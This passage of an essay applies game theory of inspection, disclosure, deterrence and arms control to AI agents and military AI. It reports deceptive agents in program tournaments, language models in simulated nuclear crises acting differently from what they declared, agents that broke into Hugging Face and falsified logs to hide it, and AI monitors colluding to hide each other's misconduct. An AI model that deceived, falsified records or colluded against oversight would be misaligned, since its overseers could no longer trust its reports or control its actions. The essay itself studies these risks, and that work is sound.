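The table shows the average gains in thousands of dollars. They follow from the paper's payoffs but don't appear in the paper.

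| Alice's options | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | 0 |
| Learns exactly what the robot will do | 17.6 | 20 |
| Learns probabilities, must trust fully or walk out | 0 | 0 |
| Learns probabilities, can also trust partially | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Walking out remains an equilibrium in every row, so inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Bob must also have enough to gain from full trust, or he might settle for partial trust and a less honest robot. Kovařík and colleagues prove that there is no efficient general way to tell whether inspection will help in a given game, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. So they look for particular kinds of game where inspection does help.

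### Coordination, privacy and the order of moves

Inspection can also help when Alice and Bob have to coordinate. In one of the paper's examples, each chooses one of two projects or stays out. Whoever stays out gets 1, and they get nothing if they choose different projects. If they choose the same project, they face a trust problem like the earlier one, except that Alice can now leave with 9 from the first project or 10 from the second, and Bob loses 99 if she does. Without inspection, both stay out.

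As before, Bob can lower his robot's rate of cooperation until Alice is indifferent between trusting it and walking out, so she gains nothing by learning the exact rate. But by inspecting the robot, she also learns which project it will choose. Bob slightly prefers the first project and Alice the second, so in equilibrium Bob's robots don't always choose the same one. Without inspecting, Alice might guess wrong and get nothing instead of 9 or 10, so inspecting is worthwhile. Because she often inspects, Bob would do worse by sending a robot that always steals.

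Sometimes less accurate prediction is better for both sides. Suppose Bob must put his share of the profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can predict the robot's random draws, she can predict the password and take the money, so Bob refuses to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities, a randomly chosen password stays safe, and inspection can support the deal.

Inspecting the probabilities can't help both sides if the robot sees Alice's move before making its own. In the partial-trust game, Bob could then program the robot to steal whenever it saw partial trust. Partial trust would be worthless to Alice, so Bob could lower cooperation under full trust to 83.3% again. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Bob can program the robot to respond as harshly as possible to every move except the one he wants, and to leave Alice no better off for making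 that move than she could guarantee herself anyway.

### Disclosing information on conditions

Even when both sides are honest, a deal can fail because neither wants to reveal what it knows. Suppose a seller's cost is $40 and a buyer would pay up to $60, but neither knows the other's figure. If the seller reveals the cost first, the buyer can offer $41. If neither reveals anything, both may hold out for a better price and lose the sale. A program could reveal its owner's figure only if the other program's code shows that it will do the same and then accept the midpoint. If both sides use such programs, they trade at $50. (The prices are invented.)

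DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that can disclose private information conditionally. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that this approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical, and that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Reading the code also doesn't show whether the owner entered a true figure. A seller who falsely claimed a cost of $50 would get $55 instead of $50, so the figures would need an independent check.

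### Language models that read programs and prose

Language models could make these ideas more practical because they can interpret code without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were removed, and 84% when every variable and function name was also scrambled. Models were less accurate when the programs used randomness.

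Newer models may well do better, but errors of this size could matter, because Alice loses money if more than one in six of the robots she fully trusts steal.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language-model agents write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code as input, and the agents could rewrite their programs between matches. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents gained only moderately at the expense of the cooperative ones, and they did not do substantially better than their opponents overall.

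This isn't strong evidence that readable code caused cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on rules like tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each match lasted ten rounds, so such rules could encourage cooperation without anyone reading code.

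Glass removed the repetition and replaced the code with short documents in plain English. In each encounter, one player could share 60 units equally or take them all, and the two then swapped roles. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy required. The highest-scoring strategy, which shared only with those who would share with it, scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other language models agreed with Claude on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the documents were clear enough for different readers to interpret them almost identically.

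When two copies of the winning strategy met, its text allowed both to share or both to take, and Claude chose sharing. But two strategies took from each other even though both rewarded sharing and punished taking. One punished players who shared with everybody, because their generosity helps exploiters, and the other protected those players.

The language models in this experiment applied strategies they were given rather than choosing their own. Glass also assumed that each extra unit is worth less to a player than the last, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would create no joint gain, and always taking would do as well as the best conditional strategies.

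### Whether the inspected copy is the one deployed

Even perfectly accurate inspection helps only if Bob sends the robot that Alice examined. If he could swap it unseen, he would send one that steals, because that pays 100 instead of 20.

A language-model agent can change in many ways after an inspection because its behaviour depends on its instructions and tools as well as on the underlying model. This was true of the student-built agents that Shapira and colleagues studied. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, an agent writing a new program saw only its rival's code from the previous match. Only the finished program received the rival's current code.

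One solution is for a third party to hold and run the inspected copy. In Glass's tournament, for example, the players hand over their strategies and a separate model carries them out. Two companies might accept such a host, but rival states would probably find it harder to agree on one.

Even if Alice has the right copy, she may not be able to read it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that another agent can't usefully read a neural network's behaviour from the millions of numbers that make it up. They propose having language models write ordinary programs to act in their place. Other agents can read these programs, but a company that bargained this way would give up some of the flexibility it wanted from a language model.

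### Whether inspection is affordable

In the trust game, Alice can profit from exact prediction if it costs less than about 16.7. If she learns only the probabilities and can trust partially, the limit is about 4.8. In the model, one payment reveals the probability precisely. If she instead had to estimate it by running a copy of the robot repeatedly, 100 runs would typically leave an error of about three percentage points. She would need around 170 runs to distinguish a robot with a probability of 88.2% from one with 83.3% with reasonable confidence.

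Without a copy, she would have to infer the robot's rules from its behaviour. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on this task, using 75 hidden game-playing programs. The models watched each program play, could design opponents to test it, and then wrote a program meant to imitate it. The best model closed 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the target, and the weakest closed 34%. One small model closed 51% for about six cents per attempt, while the most expensive cost $7 to $13. A rough copy is therefore cheap, but Alice may need a much more accurate one.

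Bob can also affect how hard his robot is to understand. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that he might make this easier when he wants Alice's trust, and deliberately obscure the robot's design when their interests conflict. A company could therefore have good reason to make its agents readable to partners but not to competitors.

### Whether disclosure invites exploitation

What Alice learns to trust Bob might also help her beat him. Rahmani and colleagues gave models reconstructed code and asked them to write programs to defeat the original. Having the code gave the models a measurable advantage, especially the weaker ones, which struggled to find an effective counter-strategy without it. In the MIT negotiation contest, agents that revealed their bargaining positions got worse deals.

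Bob could reduce this danger by disclosing less. In the partial-trust game, Alice needs to know only whether the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. A trusted inspector could examine the code and tell her whether it does, without revealing how the robot bargains.

But disclosing less can make cooperation harder. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that receive only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation could last in equilibrium and how much emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

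Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a danger, because some safety methods use one AI system to check another. If both systems would gain by keeping quiet about each other's misconduct, cooperation between them defeats the check. The people in charge would then want each system to be readable to them but not to the other.

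## What deterrence requires a rival to predict

A state deters an attack by convincing a rival that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. So even enemies need to predict each other in some respects. The rival has to expect that an attack will probably bring a response. It also has to expect that nobody will attack it if it holds back, because otherwise it has little reason to hold back. It doesn't have to know where the state's submarines are or when its troops will move, and a state that revealed this might lose the ability to respond.

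### The 20% threshold

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the victim does nothing and loses 40 if the victim responds. (The numbers here and in the other worked examples below are invented.) If the attacker thinks the chance of a response is q, attacking is worth on average

10(1 − q) − 40q = 10 − 50q

This is negative whenever q is above 20%. A state could therefore announce that it will toss a coin after any attack and respond if the coin lands heads. A rival who believed the announcement would expect to lose 15 by attacking, although nobody could predict the toss.

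Suppose the state follows the same rule but keeps it secret. A rival who guesses that the chance of a response is 30% still holds back. One who guesses 10% expects to gain 5 and attacks, and half the time the attack leads to a war that announcing the rule would have prevented. Randomising doesn't weaken deterrence here, but keeping the rule secret might. Secrecy can also help a state that is less willing to fight than its rivals think, such as one that would respond only 5% of the time.

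When China entered the Korean War in 1950, it hid its troops so well that they couldn't deter the United Nations forces, though the secrecy gave China a major tactical advantage once the fighting began. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who found it hard to explain why China sent its troops in so secretly. An early and conspicuous arrival might have persuaded the United Nations forces to stop at around Pyongyang.

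The rival's other expectation, that it will be safe if it holds back, changes the threshold. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability r that the state will attack it anyway, at a cost of 30, and that attacking now would prevent this. Holding back is then worth −30r instead of 0, so the chance of a response has to be above

20% + 0.6r

If r is 10%, the threshold rises to 26%. If r is 50%, the threshold is also 50%, so tossing a coin is no longer enough. Each side's fear may also increase the other's, since a state that expects its rival to strike first has more reason to strike first itself. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could reason their way into a war like this.

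### Threats that leave something to chance

An investor randomises orders so that rivals can't anticipate them. *Randomization of threats and promises* (Schelling, 1959) gives the same reason for randomising in games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But someone who makes a threat wants the other side to anticipate what will happen. Randomising can still help by turning a threat that is too terrible to believe into a smaller, believable one.

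In Schelling's illustration, as retold by History News Network, two people are stuck together at the edge of a cliff. When one gives in, both go free and the other wins a large prize. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can dance closer and closer to the edge, and will win if the other is less willing to risk an accident.

States can do something similar by stationing troops where an attacker would have to fight them. Suppose an unanswered attack costs the defender 12, while a full war costs each side 40. Once the attack has happened, a defender with a free choice would rather lose 12 than 40. The rival knows this and ignores any threat of war. The troops change the calculation if their presence creates a 25% chance that the fighting will spread whatever the leaders want. The attacker then expects

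0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5

and does better to hold back. If it attacks anyway, the defender loses 19 on average, compared with 40 if war were certain. The defender therefore wants the risk to be a little above 20% and no higher.

This argument assumes that the rival can see the danger, knows that attacking would trigger it, and can avoid it by holding back. Secret troops would deter nobody. And if the troops might start a war even if the rival didn't attack, the rival would have less to gain from restraint.

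### When doubt takes the place of weapons

In Schelling's argument, the rival knows what risk it is running. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) considers a rival who doesn't know whether the other side has advanced weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite evidence that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove outsiders' doubts, because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies.

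In their model, a small state can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It can then either admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, or turn them away. A big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove who won't attack, a hawk who will attack whatever the inspectors find, or an opportunist who will attack if the small state is probably unarmed. The small state doesn't know which kind of leader it faces. The big power can't rule out that the small state's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists.

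If inspections always reveal the truth, opportunists attack whenever they find no weapons. In Baliga and Sjöström's main case, the small state therefore always tries to arm. Without inspections, an opportunist has to guess. With the payoffs from the earlier example, a 20% chance that the small state has weapons is enough to deter an attack, so the state has less reason to build them.

In the full model, opportunists differ in how much they would gain, so some still attack. If the small state sometimes tries to arm and sometimes doesn't, the chance of an attack must equal

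cost of the programme ÷ (chance of success × benefit of the weapons in a war)

because only then is arming exactly worth its cost. If the programme costs 3 and has a 50% chance of producing weapons worth 20 in a war, the chance of attack is 30%. A state that does get weapons also keeps quiet, because the big power might take an announcement as a sign that its leader is crazy.

When weapons are expensive, ambiguity reduces arming so much that every kind of big-power leader is better off without inspections. But if weapons cost so much that the small state wouldn't build them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. When weapons are cheaper, some opportunists would prefer inspections, because they could then avoid attacking a state that has weapons. Such attacks are also the main danger for the small state. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed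 Iraq had the weapons, so the doubt Iraq had encouraged did not protect it.

A state may also face enemies who would react in opposite ways to its military strength. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) considers one adversary inclined to attack a weak country and another inclined to attack before a country becomes strong. Ambiguity about its strength can then be the state's best policy, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

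Ambiguity about intentions may also deter. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models US policy towards Taiwan, which leaves open whether the United States would defend the island. It concludes that this ambiguity deters China as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan prepares as if it wouldn't. Suppose both governments know only that the chance of American help is between 10% and 60%, and each plans for the figure that is worse for itself. China plans for 60% and doesn't attack, while Taiwan plans for 10% and spends more on its own defence. In the coin-toss example, by contrast, keeping the rule secret put deterrence at risk. Ambiguity deters here because China assumes the worst. A more optimistic government might plan for 10% and attack.

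### How secrecy can lead to war

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states fight when they could agree on the likely result of a war and avoid its losses. One of his answers was that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If they are evenly matched, each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side at least 40. But suppose there is a 30% chance that A has a secret weapon that would let it win 80% of the time. A strong A expects 70 from war and will refuse anything less. B can offer 70, which A will always accept, and keep 30. Or B can offer 40, keep 60 if A is weak, and end up with 10 from a war if A is strong. That averages

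0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45

so B makes the low offer, and there is a war 30% of the time. A strong A could say that it is strong, but a weak A would say the same in order to get 70.

Fearon assumes that each state acts as a single rational player, that war harms both sides, and that neither can check what the other says about itself. He shows that secrecy can then cause a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid.

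In Fearon's account, states already have secrets when they begin to bargain. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that start with no secrets and each decide how much to arm before they bargain. They find that the states have reason to keep each other uncertain about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war.

A simple game shows why. A can secretly arm, which lowers its payoff by 2, and B can challenge A or leave it alone. If A is unarmed, a challenge takes 10 from A and gives it to B. If A is armed, they fight, and A loses another 5 while B loses 15. If B were sure that A had armed, it would never challenge, so A would do better not to arm. If B were sure that A hadn't, it would always challenge, so A would do better to arm. As in the early-or-late guessing game, neither side can settle on a fixed action. In equilibrium, A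 arms 40% of the time, B challenges 40% of the time, and they fight 16% of the time.

In this game, A would do better if it could show B its weapons. It would pay 2 for them and face no challenge, instead of losing 4 on average. Real states could often show theirs. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have found many inexpensive ways to prove what they can do, but states still conceal a great deal. One likely reason is that an enemy who knows about a weapon can prepare for it.

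Some kinds of uncertainty can make war less likely. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises a study by Bas and Schub, which found that states tend to avoid wars whose outcome is uncertain, including when they don't know whether other countries would join in. This is compatible with Fearon's argument, because a government that knows it can't foresee the result has reason to be careful, while one that expects a weak opponent may keep pressing its demands and end up facing a strong one.

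### Inspections that reassure and expose

Inspection is an obvious remedy for secrecy, but a rival can also use what inspectors find to plan an attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it endangers the state. They assume that a deal needs monitoring to be believable and that the information monitoring reveals also helps an enemy.

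Suppose a state promises to keep no more than 20 missile launchers and hides them among 200 shelters. A rival has 60 warheads, each of which can destroy one shelter. If it fired at random, it would destroy six launchers on average and face retaliation from the other 14. If inspectors opened every shelter and reported which ones held launchers, the rival could destroy all 20 with 20 warheads. Inspectors could instead open 50 shelters at random and let the state move its launchers afterwards. They would find about five launchers if the state was honest and about ten if it had secretly doubled its force, which is usually enough to tell the difference. The rival would then know roughly how many launchers the state has, but not which shelters they moved to.

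This works because the number is reassuring and only the location is dangerous. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a single fact is both reassuring and dangerous, because a small state without weapons is no threat but is also safe for an opportunist to attack. The big power can't promise beforehand that it won't take advantage, so it gives up this tempting information by not asking for inspections.

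Military AI may be closer to this harder case. To check how an AI system would respond to an attack, inspectors would probably want its code or a copy to test. Attackers needed only a copy of the Go program KataGo to find its blind spots. A state can move its launchers after an inspection, but removing a weakness from a trained model might be much harder. KataGo's developer had difficulty removing the weaknesses that the attackers found.

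Investors can hide orders from rivals while a regulator sees them all. States have no comparable authority above them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Baliga and Sjöström note that Israel, India and Pakistan never signed it and that North Korea withdrew.

### Predictable to whom?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) makes a similar distinction for military AI systems, which need to be predictable to their operators but not to adversaries. An adversary could easily use decoys to exhaust an air-defence system that always reacted to them in the same way, while a system that surprised its own commanders might fire at a civilian aircraft.

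Deterrence also requires an adversary to predict whether the state will respond and whether it will leave a peaceful rival alone. A government can't reliably assure a rival of either if it doesn't know what its own AI system will do. Fearon's argument assumes that a state knows its own strength and resolve. In a preliminary draft, *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) questions this assumption, since government agencies may know things that the people deciding on war do not. An AI system that nobody fully understood would make that problem worse, because no agency would know what the system would do either.

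But automation can also make a response easier to predict. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control over whether the threats are carried out. Troops who might start a war whatever their leaders want make a threat credible for the same reason. In both cases, the drawback is that they might start a war that nobody provoked.

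### Simulated crises played by language models

Payne summarises two studies from 2024 that tested how language models behave in such crises. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave a US-China crisis scenario to language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

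Payne examined prediction more directly in his own study. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn, each player forecast its rival's next move, declared what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the declaration. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored as 1,000. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% chance of escalating by accident, and the rival couldn't tell that the escalation was unintended.

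Overall, the models did what they had declared about 70% of the time, though Gemini did so only 50% of the time. Claude did what it had declared in 84% of its least aggressive actions, but went further than it had declared in 60 to 70% of the more serious ones. A rival who learned to trust Claude's declarations from its least aggressive actions would therefore have been wrong about most of the more serious ones.

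The forecasts were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, where the average error ranged from 85 points for Claude to 149 for Gemini. They could fail badly when a deadline approached. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without one and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline it won six out of eight, and it used nuclear weapons in every game. In one of them it had often declared more than it did, so Gemini expected a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike instead, and the accident rule turned this into all-out war. (One of Payne's footnotes says that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, but the main text attributes it to the accident.)

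The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model made even a minimal concession, although eight of the available options were concessions.

The rules of the game probably explain part of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a player who backed down was likely to lose. A model also saw its rival's declaration only on the following turn, so a threat couldn't affect what the rival did that turn. In the last-turn nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's declaration matched the action it chose, but Gemini couldn't read it beforehand. Payne's instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the models' talk about using unpredictability as a weapon may have come from the role they were given.

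Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, but the evidence is a single game in which two copies of Claude treated each other's threats as credible and reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and that newer models may behave differently.

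GPT-5.2's rivals had a long record of its restraint, but their forecasts failed when its behaviour changed as it was running out of time. A government that relied on an AI adviser's past behaviour could make the same mistake about its own system.

### A US-China channel for AI incidents

Accidents occurred in 86% of Payne's games, and the players had no reliable way to tell a rival that an escalation was unintended. The United States and China have agreed to create a way to do this for real AI incidents.

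On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the subject AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what the two sides would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

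In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the US and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. The two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel was still under development on 12 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

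Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that he expects one trigger for using the channel to be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country without authorisation. This happened between American companies in July, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed for the article, gave another example of what the channel might cover, an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other.

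An early warning could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government that had attacked on purpose could also call the attack an accident, which is the difficulty Fearon described, so the message alone proves little. The warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything, or came with logs and technical details that let the victim stop the damage. But those details might also expose how the system works, and Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

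Past talks suggest that trust will be limited. US and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

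### Which lessons carry over from markets

In trading, people who behave predictably lose money because rivals learn their patterns and exploit them. This depends on cheap, frequent experiments. The eight firms in Clark-Joseph's study could buy a single futures contract, lose a few dollars and try again minutes later. A state that wants to know whether another would respond to an invasion can't find out by starting several wars.

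This gives a state less reason to hide how it would respond, but it also makes the state's rule harder to prove. Suppose a rival thinks a state responds to either 50% or 10% of provocations, and considers the two equally likely. The rival puts the chance of a response at 30%, which is enough to deter it. If it then sees one provocation go unanswered, its estimate falls to 24%. After two, the estimate falls to 19%, just below the threshold, and the rival attacks. But a state that really does respond half the time would leave two provocations in a row unanswered a quarter of the time. A trading firm that made the same mistake could observe hundreds more cases and correct it.

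Traders and states also differ in what they want others to believe. An investor loses money if rivals learn that it intends to keep buying, whereas a state that intends to respond to an attack wants everyone to know. If AI made exploitation as common between armies as it is on stock exchanges, states would have more reason to hide the location and timing of their forces, but they would still have good reason to convince rivals that they would respond to an attack.

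Some lessons from markets still apply despite this difference. A navy can randomize its patrol routes for the same reason a trader varies the timing of orders, and it can say publicly that it does so without helping anyone find its ships. In Yang and Zhu's model, investors add more noise when rivals get better at detecting their orders, and better sensors would give armies a similar reason to move their forces less predictably. Announcements also need something to back them up. Index funds can announce their trades because their published rules determine what they buy, and stationing troops in an ally's territory similarly backs up a promise to defend it.

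The comparison with markets is closest when states test each other often and with little risk or expense. Cyber intrusions are the clearest example, since an AI agent can probe a network thousands of times, and the defender's software may react the same way each time. States also test each other, more slowly, by flying aircraft towards a border to see which radars switch on. In these contests, defenders have much the same reason as traders to randomise or conceal what they do.

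Training an AI system to mislead rivals about how it handles daily probes might weaken deterrence if the same system also advises on how to respond to a serious attack. Its behaviour in a serious attack might then become harder to predict too. A government could limit this risk by using separate systems, or by stating publicly what would bring a response and having people decide whether to respond.

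### Whether human leaders are any easier to predict

Human leaders are also hard to predict, because they bluff, change their minds and lose office. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if uncertainty causes wars, their outbreak must be partly random, so no one could use a theory to predict exactly when they will happen. When deterrence has worked, it has done so even though no one could know exactly what a leader was thinking.

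This is a good argument against the view that deterrence requires full transparency. In the 20% example, the attacker needs only a rough idea of the odds of a response, and a leader with a 50% chance of responding deters as well as a machine with the same chance. AI makes matters worse only if it leaves rivals less able to judge whether a response is likely or whether restraint is safe.

Predictions about a rival could give a government false confidence. Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that certainty about an opponent makes peace more likely when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders often overrate the precision of what they know, which can make war more likely. A government that could run a copy of its rival's AI adviser might feel very sure of what the rival would do. But the copy might lack the real system's instructions, or might never have been tested under a deadline.

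Human leaders are also less alike than copies of a model. If one leader misreads a warning, an adviser or a general may read it differently. Agencies that all use the same model may all make the same mistake, so the rival has less reason to expect that someone will notice it.

It is still unclear how much AI would change a rival's ability to predict a state's decisions. Payne's games had no human players, and the experiment that compared models with human experts found the models more aggressive, but that doesn't show whether they are harder to predict. The 2024 agreement between the United States and China would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons, at least, with leaders whose behaviour other governments have had decades to study.
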